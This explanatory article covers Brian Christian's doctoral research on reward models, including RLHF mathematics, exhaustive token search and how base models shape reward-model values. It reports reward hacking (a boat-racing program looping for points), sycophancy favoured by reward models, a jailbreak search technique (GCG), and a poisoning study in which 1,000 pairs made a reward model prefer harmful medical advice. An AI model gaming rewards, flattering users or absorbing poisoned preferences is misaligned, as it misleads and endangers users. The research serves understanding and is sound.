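# Brian Christian's Oxford doctoral research on human values and reward models

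## The research question and how reward models work

Brian Christian is an American author who did a doctorate in experimental psychology at the University of Oxford from 2023 to 2026. His doctoral research concerns what people value, how they choose, and how well reward models capture each. A reward model is a neural network, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and gives the pair a single score meant to predict human preference. Chatbot developers use reward models in place of human judges because training requires far more judgments than people could make. The chatbot learns to write responses that score well, so faulty scores can lead it to behave badly.

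Christopher Summerfield, a computational neuroscientist who has also worked at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, supervised Christian's doctorate in Oxford's Human Information Processing lab. The University of Oxford's *Brian Christian* page lists Jakob Foerster from engineering science and Tsvetomira Dumbalska from experimental psychology as co-supervisors. The thesis, *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*, won the Trappes Exhibition, a thesis examination prize at Lincoln College, in 2026. Christian has been a research fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, since that year, according to the *Research* page of his website. His papers from the doctoral years also cover topics other than reward models, including how people choose dishes in a restaurant and bias in chat models.

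### From a book to a doctorate

Christian was 39 when he became a student again. His book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a history of attempts to make machine-learning systems follow human norms and values. He told Wood (2024), in *Brian Christian*, an interview for Oxford's alumni pages, that finishing the book left him with "unfinished business". Questions he had first asked as a writer had become research questions, and he wanted to go deeper into some of them.

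His main complaint in that interview was that most AI systems assume people are essentially rational maximisers of utility, a single quantity that measures how good each outcome is for them. Addiction, compulsion and the chocolate bars that supermarkets put by the checkout are all evidence against this assumption. He said computer scientists had in effect written a "giant IOU" that read "insert actual model of human decision making here".

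He also had a more specific objection to the idea of reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can, things have a set reward value that the learner pursues. Christian's counterexample was Aesop's fox, who fails to reach the grapes and then lowers their value by deciding they were sour anyway. If people do this routinely, then what they value depends partly on which goals they have taken up or abandoned, and a fixed table of rewards can't describe their values. In 2024 he planned both simulations and human studies on such questions. On his website he now emphasizes the reward models themselves more, calling them "rich but flawed artifacts" for expressing human preferences.

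Christian's essay *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), from the middle of the doctorate, connects the two interests. In it, he asks whether a machine could look after someone and recounts how AI researchers came to learn rewards from people. At first they wrote the rewards by hand, and programs exploited loopholes in them. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program left the track for a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing, and circled there indefinitely. By then, researchers had also tried to infer the reward from demonstrations, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. A Stanford team used it in the 2000s to teach a model helicopter stunts from human pilots' demonstrations.

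Training a system by demonstration doesn't work for tasks that people can't demonstrate. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. Most people can't perform a backflip or specify one in numbers, but they can recognise one at once. So the researchers showed a person two video clips at a time and asked which was closer to a backflip. The robot learned the move from a few hundred of these choices, made over about an hour. OpenAI soon applied the method to text.

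In Christian's view, each change of technique also changes whose wishes the machine serves. A learner that infers its reward from one person's behaviour takes on that person's goals, so if the person is a compulsive gambler, it will help them gamble. A chatbot trained on the choices of many paid raters gives roughly the answer that a focus group would most approve of. Neither is the same as acting in someone's interest. Christian points to the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting and liking are separate systems in the brain, and to campaigners who asked social-media companies to serve what users would endorse in retrospect. A record of choices alone leaves out whether people liked what they chose or would endorse it later. Christian offers these ideas as suggestions more than a theory, and gives no formula for including them in a reward model.

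### From comparisons to a chatbot

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has learnt to predict text and has then been trained on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on RLHF, describes the steps that follow in *Lecture 1*.

Developers first collect preference pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. In Lambert's example, the prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response attributes the color to air molecules scattering short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other attributes it to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the label records only that it was preferred.

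Next comes the reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number at the end of the response, where the model would otherwise predict the next token (a word, part of a word, or a symbol). The labels contain no numbers, only winners, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it by giving each item a positive strength and setting its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strengths are e raised to the power of the scores, the rule becomes

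P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

This is the logistic function of the score difference. It gives one half when the scores are equal and approaches certainty as the gap grows. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner.

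Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives A a probability of about 0.82 of winning. The loss is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A and about 1.70 if the annotator chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.18. The slope of the loss is 0.82 for the unexpected label and 0.18 for the expected one, so the correction to the scores is about four and a half times as large when the label is unexpected.

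Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the loss would also stay the same if every answer to one prompt got an extra 100 and the answers to another got nothing extra. Only the order of the responses to a single prompt and the gaps between their scores are therefore meaningful. A 2.0 for a piece of tax advice and a 0.5 for a limerick do not mean that the reward model rates the tax advice higher. Scores from different reward models can't be compared directly either, because each model has its own arbitrary zero.

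Last, developers train the chatbot. It writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

average score − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the chatbot's own responses, of the log probability it now gives them minus the log probability that the starting model gave them.) The number β sets the price of moving.

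Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that if the optimisation succeeds completely, the chatbot's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the finished chatbot writes A about 4.5 times as often as B when β is 1, and over three million times as often when β is 0.1. A response that the starting model would never write still has zero probability, whatever its score.

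The penalty is needed because the reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, longer or more flattering. A small β weakens the penalty, which makes high-scoring but poor responses more likely.

### How much developers still use reward models

Developers have more alternatives to learned reward models in 2026 than they had when Christian enrolled. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, they increasingly base the reward on that check. For other tasks, they may have a language model grade the answer against a written rubric. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback has also replaced human labels as the default, and estimates that one human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. The leading labs still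 buy human preference data and consider it a competitive advantage.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI describe reward models as the predominant mechanism in RLHF. That fits Lambert's account if RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. He also finds that language models with grading instructions tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward modelling, though they are cheaper to set up. Use of the drift penalty has declined faster than use of reward models. Automatic checks are much harder to exploit than a learned score, and the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, train without the penalty. So research on reward models is most relevant to qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and judgement, which are also where the word "values" fits best.

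### The theory of choice and the finished model

Christian asks what account of human choice this training assumes and what the trained reward model learns. A reward model could reproduce its annotators' choices perfectly and still misdescribe what they value, as it would with the gambler. Even if the theory of choice is sound, the network could learn something else from quirks in the data or from the language model it was built from.

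The Bradley–Terry rule allows for more error in people's choices than the phrase "rational maximisers" suggests. In the example, the annotator has an 18% chance of picking the lower-scoring response. But the rule allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the gap between the scores widens. If annotators lean towards the more confident of two answers even when it is wrong, the rule cannot distinguish that bias from a real preference. Confident answers therefore get higher scores, and more labels with the same bias only entrench those scores.

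The rule also assumes that preferences are more orderly than they may be. If A beats B with probability 0.82 and B beats C with probability 0.82, the gaps add up to 3.0, so A must beat C with probability 0.95. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that real preferences are sometimes circular when the options are complex, and that they shift with framing and over a labelling session. The rule also hides disagreement between people. When 82 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is 1.5, whether each annotator wavers or two groups hold firm and opposite views.

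These assumptions predate chatbots. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. Lambert thinks that essentially none of these axioms holds in RLHF. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also traces defining values as preferences to rational choice theory, and finds that this approach dominates both the theory and the practice of alignment. Lambert defends Bradley–Terry only as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and says that it worked. Christian overstated the problem when he told Wood that there was no real way to account for impulse and emotion in the algorithms. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, published two months earlier, takes its training loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Lambert lists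 it among several alternatives to paired comparison that developers seldom use extensively.

Finding out what a reward model has learnt takes experiments, and for years few people ran them. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers and outsiders tested finished chatbots heavily, while reward models were mostly unreleased and not rigorously evaluated. Sodhi and colleagues have since examined two of OpenAI's reward models. They trained a language model to write rubrics that would make a second model, grading by the rubric, agree with the reward model as often as possible, and then they read the rubrics. The reward model trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users favoured responses that accepted the user's premise and confidently confirmed it, which the researchers call mild sycophancy.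 The one trained on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies put more weight on accuracy and directness. However, the two groups judged different prompts and responses, so the difference between the reward models can't be attributed to the people alone.

A rubric of this kind is a summary in words that depends on which pairs of responses the researchers used. Christian and his colleagues instead used a single short prompt and tested every token in the reward model's vocabulary as a possible answer.

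## Scoring every one-word answer

Christian presented the method, called exhaustive token search, with Hannah Rose Kirk, Jessica Thompson, Summerfield and Dumbalska at FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers can score every possible one-token answer to a prompt and know for certain which ones score highest and lowest. The team calls these the optimal and pessimal tokens. A complete search of two-token answers is impractical because there are billions of them.

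### Ten models and one question

The team took ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Six were based on Llama and four on Gemma.

The researchers gave each model a conversation in which the user asks "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the reply is a single token. They recorded the model's score for every token in its vocabulary. Llama has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000, so this prompt produced nearly 1.8 million scores across the models. The researchers did the same for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". Most of the tokens, such as word fragments and scraps of programming code, make no sense as answers. Common words often have several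 tokens each, with different capitals or a leading space, so one word can fill several places at the top of a list.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the same developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" in the first two places and "felicity" third, followed by several more spellings of "love", then "sonder" (a recent coinage for the realisation that strangers have lives as full as one's own), "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" in the first three places and "LOVE" fourth, followed by "LIFE". Since the two models shared preference data, the obvious explanation for the difference was their base models, which the follow-up study tested.

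The team compared ranks because each model's scores have their own arbitrary zero. One model's scores averaged −30.4 across the shared tokens, and another's averaged +16.6. The variance also differed, from less than 0.001 in one model to about 12 in another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) also avoids comparing score gaps across reward models. Ranks can be compared across models as long as the comparison covers only tokens that both vocabularies contain.

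### Does a one-word answer mean anything?

Developers train reward models on full responses, so a strange ranking of single words might only reflect how unusual the test is. The team therefore used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique that security researchers devised to find strings that make chatbots ignore their safety rules, to search for longer answers that score highly. It starts from a placeholder answer, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score most, tries them, and repeats.

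On the small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring short answers to "greatest" were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with formatting marks around them. For "worst" they were "regret" and "despair". When the researchers dropped the words "in one word" and allowed longer answers, the search produced ungrammatical strings, some with emoji, about love or about how subjective the question is. The themes match those of the single tokens. This kind of search can miss the highest-scoring answer, and the strings are so odd that a chatbot would hardly ever write them.

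The wording of the prompt also matters. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report a test in which a reward model should score a morally acceptable action above an unacceptable one. One model got 39% of the pairs right when the prompt was a fixed general question, and over 99% when it stated what kind of answer was wanted. A ranking from three prompts could also depend heavily on their wording. The 2026 follow-up expanded the set to 54 prompts and found consistent differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based models, which supports that result, but it didn't repeat every analysis described below.

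### What makes two models agree

To compare two rankings, the team used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of tokens and subtracts the share that the two models put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. The researchers then looked for features that predicted which models had similar rankings. They tried four: base model, developer, number of parameters, and position on RewardBench. For position they used

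closeness = 1 / (1 + difference in rank),

so neighbours on the leaderboard get 0.5 and models nine places apart get 0.1.

Each of the four features predicted similarity when tested alone, but in a regression with all four, leaderboard position had nearly all the predictive power. The best-fitting combination contained leaderboard position (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), which together explained 80% of the variation in similarity. The strong effect of leaderboard position is unsurprising, since RewardBench measures agreement with a fixed set of human and other reference judgments, and models that agree with the same judgments tend to agree with each other.

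The evidence here that the base model influences token ranks is weaker than it can sound, and a more direct test was needed. The follow-up cites this analysis for the claim that over a quarter of the variance in token ranks "could be attributed to" the base model (R² = .27), but that figure comes from a regression with the base model as the only predictor. Adding leaderboard position removes most of the effect, and in the four-feature version the remaining effect (p < .10) falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ten models also give only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

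### Framing and familiar words

All ten score distributions had a longer tail at the top than at the bottom. Most tokens scored low, and a few good answers scored much higher. The team interprets this as a sign that reward models distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. The skew alone is weak evidence for that, because most tokens are poor answers, and even a perfect judge would give them similarly low scores.

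A second analysis avoids the junk by using only words whose emotional value human experts had coded. One of its two word lists rates words from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). For each model, the researchers measured how steeply the score rose with the rating, separately for positive and negative words. With the "greatest" prompt, the slope was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models, and with the "best" prompt in nine. With the "worst" prompt, scores were on average more sensitive to the rating among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this individually.

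The team compares this to framing effects in people. Suppose people are choosing between an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks and a dull one with few. They tend to pick the exciting one when asked which to book, because of its attractions, but also when asked which to cancel, because of its drawbacks. These answers are inconsistent, since cancelling one holiday means keeping the other.

The parallel is loose. "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" are separate questions, and someone with perfectly consistent preferences would also attend to pleasant words for one and unpleasant words for the other. Some tokens, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both, but this isn't inconsistent either, because they are reasonable ways to dodge either question. The finding does show that a reward model's scores for "worst" are not simply its scores for "best"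 reversed.

This also leads the researchers to worry that reward models may be less able to distinguish between bad responses, where safety matters most, because annotators are usually asked which response is better, not which is worse. The idea is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it changed the question put to the reward model rather than the one put to annotators.

Common words also scored higher than rare ones. The team tested whether word frequencies from a large collection of British English predicted scores. Pleasant words tend to be common, so they repeated the test with emotional value held constant. The table gives the number of models in which more frequent words scored significantly higher.

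| Prompt | Frequency alone | With emotional value held constant |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "greatest" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The pleasantness of common words accounts for most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst", which makes "worst" the more convincing case.

The team likens this to the mere-exposure effect, the psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1968 finding that people come to like things more as they encounter them more often. But the researchers did not vary exposure. They found a correlation between scores and how common words are in English, and annotators who prefer plain words would also produce one. The team suggests the correlation comes from the base model, which learnt to predict text and so gives common words higher probabilities.

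If that is right, a reward model that favours common words would add to the advantage they already have in the model that the chatbot starts from. That might help explain why chatbots' prose is so often generic, but the team didn't train a chatbot to test this.

### The models against 12,515 people

To compare the rankings with what people think, the team used data from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two entries from Wikipedia, with pictures, and answer "Which do you rank higher?" The site turns the answers into ratings using the Elo system from chess, in which a win over a highly rated opponent counts for more. The data covered 12,515 users, 7,530 entries and about 1.8 million comparisons.

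The researchers had the ten reward models score the same entries as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The entries average about two words and include phrases such as "Freedom of the press", so this part of the study also goes beyond single tokens.

Tau between a model and the people averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two models it averaged 0.55. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so if we ignore ties, the share in the same order is (tau + 1)/2. A typical model therefore agreed with the people on about 65% of pairs, and two typical models agreed with each other on about 78%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

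People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the models ranked both around 320th on average, which is still in the top 5%. The gap was much wider for "Electronics", which people ranked 78th and the models 3,966th. The models' favourites were mostly feelings and ideals. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, although one chose "Sports bra" and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. Agreement was weaker among the hundred entries people ranked lowest (tau of 0.08) than among the hundred they ranked highest (0.19). People ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most models ranked it substantially higher.

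It's hard to say how much the 0.29 should count against reward models, mainly because the team had no data on individual users and couldn't work out how well one half of them would have agreed with the other half. The 0.29 would be quite good if two groups of people reached only 0.4, but dismal if they reached 0.9. The site's users are also self-selected and aren't paid to answer carefully, and some entries had only six comparisons while "Evolution" had 3,195. In addition, the users were asked "Which do you rank higher?", which is vaguer than asking what is "greatest" and leaves more room to rank the universe above love because it is bigger or because nothing would exist without it.

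The figure of 0.55 avoids these problems because all the models scored answers to the same question and no human raters were involved. Developers offer each of these reward models as a stand-in for human preference. If two of them order more than a fifth of pairs of answers differently, a developer who swaps one for the other also changes what the chatbot learns to value.

### Words for groups of people

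The most troubling gap in the EloEverything comparison is for "Black people", which the site's users ranked about 203rd of 7,530 entries and the models ranked 6,591st on average. The gap was almost as large for sexual topics. Users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models ranked it 5,913th.

The team attributes these low scores to harmlessness training. Preference data for chatbots include many pairs in which annotators rejected a hateful or explicit response, and those responses often mention a group of people or a sexual act. A reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the words themselves, even though they are acceptable in other contexts.

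The "worst thing ever" prompt provides a test of this. A group's name should score low as the greatest thing and high as the worst if a reward model had learnt hostility to the group, but low as both if it had learnt to avoid the name. In the small Gemma-based model, the search over longer answers found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions. When the team added each token's "best" and "worst" scores, that model's lowest totals also included "Africans", "Asians", "Arabs", "Germans" and "Whites". Other models had "Muslims", "Mexicans", "Republicans" and "Democrats" near the bottom. The presence of majority groups and political parties fits avoidance better than hostility to minorities.

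The test has limits, however. No group of people is a sensible answer to either question, so some of the low scores may be correct. The team checked "Black people", the entry with the most striking gap, against the human ranking only under positively worded prompts. Establishing the cause would also require training matching reward models with and without harmlessness data, which nobody did.

A chatbot that learns to avoid a group's name can still do harm, because it may leave the group out of answers where it belongs. The team calls this linguistic erasure. Whether it happens depends on how reward models treat these words in whole sentences, and the evidence on that is mixed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined five reward models closely, including one of Christian's ten. The leading models tended to score sentences that go against racial and religious stereotypes higher than sentences that repeat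 them, but they did the reverse for gender and occupation. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. So a low score for a single word doesn't reliably predict how a model will treat the group in a sentence.

The FAccT study leaves open how a reward model's scores affect a chatbot's behaviour, which also depends on the starting model and the drift penalty. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows how easy it is to misjudge this effect. Its experiment changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt, and a recent reward model scored the same response higher under the white and male prompts. That difference can't by itself teach a chatbot to treat the groups differently, because training compares only responses to the same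 prompt. However, the same reward model had another bias that can. It gave extra reward to content tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, so a chatbot would earn more reward by answering each group differently.

### Other ways to read a reward model

A search over single tokens misses some faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. One-word answers can't reveal a bias toward long responses, and they leave little room for flattery.

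Contrastive explanations work on full responses. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes rewriting a response to change one attribute, then checking whether the reward model prefers a different answer. This gives fairly direct evidence about what changes the score, but only for attributes that researchers listed beforehand. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to remove that limit by training an explainer to propose the causes itself. It then uses the biases it finds to build corrective training data.

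Researchers can also look inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, each ideally with a meaning a person can understand. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues build one into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) uses the same tool to find features related to safety, then tests their importance by using them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean.

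An informal study of an older reward model with about 7 billion parameters shows what such features can look like. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and switching off four features connected with thanks removed much of the gain. Features like these suggest causes of a score, which a list of top-scoring words can't do, but they're incomplete, and people have to decide what each one means.

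The rubrics that Sodhi and colleagues recovered at OpenAI are the easiest to read because they are in ordinary language. The team used them on a reward model for web design and found that it put layout and typography ahead of whether the page worked, and preferred a page with broken buttons. But describing a reward model's preferences in ordinary language loses some accuracy. For the reward model trained on ordinary users' choices, the rubrics correctly predicted about 76% of its choices on new pairs.

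Exhaustive token search covers far less language than any of these methods, but it checks every response within its small range and doesn't require a list of suspected biases or a sample of responses. It also tests every reward model the same way, so it is well suited to comparing models that differ in one known respect, such as the underlying language model.

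## How the base model shapes a reward model's values

A reward model is built on a language model that has already learnt from far more text than any set of preference pairs contains. In a follow-up study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Christian and colleagues tested whether this base model could account for the split between "love" and "freedom". They went back to the ten reward models, looked for the same differences in their base models, and then trained their own reward models from different bases.

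### Measuring values with word lists

The team used a method from psychologists who study people through the words they use to draw conclusions about values from thousands of token scores. Psychology's "Big Two" dimensions of value are agency, which covers individual goals such as freedom, success and ability, and communion, which covers relationships such as love, family and friendship. A 2019 dictionary lists words for each, many of them as stems. The team completed the stems by hand because automatic completion turned "win*" into "winter" and "wing".

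The follow-up used 54 prompts. Half asked for the "best", "greatest" or "most good" thing, and half asked for the "worst", "most terrible" or "most bad". The prompts also had small variations in wording, such as "of all time" instead of "ever". For each prompt and reward model, the researchers calculated one median rank for the agency words and another for the communion words.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. Without the reversal, the result could simply mean that some words make neater answers than others, regardless of the question.

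The effect sizes were medium, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a ranking drawn at random from the family with the higher average beats one from the other family about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Even the Llama-based models therefore had more communion words than agency words at the top, and they favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

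The team repeated the exercise with a second dictionary, which sorts virtue words into five "moral foundations". The table shows which family ranked each kind of word higher.

| Words | "Best" prompts | "Worst" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
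| Fairness | Llama | no reliable difference |

Of the moral foundations, only care shows the pattern expected of a value. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, which suggests that these words score well as answers in general, not that the models favour authority. The same is true of loyalty and sanctity words in Gemma-based models. The moral-foundations results therefore show that the base model affects scores, but they are weak evidence about values.

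Model size may be a confound, because three of the four Gemma-based reward models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The later experiments largely address this problem.

### The same split before reward training

If the difference comes from the base models, it should exist before any reward training. Language models don't produce reward scores, so the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the 54 prompts and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their log probability of coming next. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal.

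Both results are highly significant (p < .001), but each data point is a prompt, so the tests show only that the difference holds across 54 wordings of much the same question in one small model from each family. They also can't show what about pretraining causes the difference, because Llama and Gemma differ in training text, architecture and vocabulary.

### Implicit rewards

The word lists cover only what psychologists thought to include. To search the whole vocabulary for whatever most separates Llama from Gemma, the team ran the mathematics of RLHF backwards. Completely successful training multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

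score = β × (log finished probability − log starting probability) + a constant.

The constant comes from the rescaling and is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Anyone who has both models can therefore work out the reward that would turn one into the other, called the implicit reward. It exists for any two models, provided that the starting model gives some probability to everything the finished model might write. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the finished one, a high implicit reward marks a token that is more probable under Llama than under Gemma.

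*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also uses this standard form, with the score divided by β. Christian and colleagues multiply the score by β in their first formula, so the second should have a factor of 1/β, but they print β there too. The error changes only the scale of the scores, so it doesn't affect their token rankings.

Raw implicit rewards have a practical problem. Suppose Gemma gives a sensible word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.6. The difference in log probability is log 6, or about 1.79. A junk token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁸ in Llama gets 9.21, although neither model would ever write it. The team therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

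mixture-weighted log ratio = ½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. The sensible word now scores 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63, and the junk token scores about 0.00000005. The weighted score is no longer the exact reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. It measures which differences would show up in what the two models write.

To test whether the score can detect a change in values, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered "best thing" questions with one of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", until the model also answered nine held-back prompts this way. They then compared it with the original model using eight candidate scores. Four of these, including the mixture-weighted ratio, ranked all ten words in the top ten. In a harder version, without the chat formatting used in training, the mixture-weighted ratio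 tied for first place with a score weighted by the altered model's probability alone. The appendix reports this tie, but the main text states that the mixture-weighted ratio beat every other measure. The researchers preferred the mixture-weighted ratio because swapping the two models simply reverses its ranking. The fine-tuning produced an extreme change, so the test doesn't show how well the score detects subtle differences.

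When applied to small Llama and Gemma models with the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the score ranked "Freedom" first of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second from last. A pair of asterisks, the code for bold type, ranked last, so the biggest difference on Gemma's side was in formatting. Llama's end of the list wasn't purely about agency, since "Friend" came sixth and "Har", which could be the start of "Harmony", came seventh.

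The team then compared seven Llama models with three Gemma models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. This is good evidence that the difference is between the two model families, not just between two particular models.

The gap also grew with model size, which the researchers take as a sign that the effect gets stronger. Another possible explanation is that the larger Gemma models were more certain of a favourite answer, which left less probability for "Freedom". When the same small Llama model was compared with increasingly large Gemma models, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29. That can only happen if the larger Gemma models gave "Freedom" less probability.

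### Training reward models on identical data

Existing reward models may differ in ways that their developers never recorded, so the team trained its own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. It trained one model from each on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. The researchers saved the Skywork models every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each version.

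The Llama-based and Gemma-based models scored words differently at first, and their scores became more similar during training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. Two reward models trained on the same annotators' choices would end up with the same ranking if only those choices mattered. These two did not, so at least one of them departs from what the annotators wanted.

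More data helped reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data made little difference. The team concludes that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more, but this estimate relies heavily on the largest run and on a single prompt.

Other comparisons were less encouraging. In an exploratory test, the researchers trained reward models from Qwen2.5 3B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and these favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones did. The gap between Qwen and Llama didn't narrow during training on Skywork, even after 106,000 pairs. The finished Skywork models also gave their highest scores to some odd tokens. The Qwen-based model's highest-scoring token was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences, and the Llama-based model's was "groot", followed by "LOVE" and ".SUCCESS".

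The team also tested the Generalizable Reward Models, which another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a large gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions. However, their training method includes a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its values. The result therefore shows that a lot of data doesn't guarantee convergence, but not how much data training without the regulariser would need.

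### Why preference data leaves the gap open

The paper describes the inherited differences as "surprisingly durable". Later work suggests the likelier reason is that ordinary preference data contain little that would change them, rather than that they are hard to change.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen chat models took on topics such as immigration during training. Training on example answers largely set these positions, and later training on standard preference data changed them very little. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected responses in such data usually take nearly the same position, so a model can't learn which position to favor by comparing them. When they built pairs whose responses took different positions, preference training did change the models' positions. Likewise, an annotator's choice between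 two explanations of a tax form does not show whether they value freedom over love.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from trying to remove a preference. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican survey answers, then trained them again on new mixtures. A second round of example answers could bring any copy back to neutral. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs using its own implicit reward instead of a separate reward model, left the copies close to where they started when the new mixture was balanced, and needed a clear majority of opposing answers to bring an extreme copy back to neutral. The experiment used chat models, but DPO minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss as reward-model training.

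The most direct evidence that reward models can change comes from Puri and Prakash's *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026). They took a Llama-based reward model already trained on 26 million preference pairs and trained it on 1,000 more that favoured harmful medical advice over sound advice. Before this, the model never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs covering eight kinds of advice. Afterwards, it did so in 88% of them. A control run that rewarded politeness in sound medical advice raised the figure to only about 10%.

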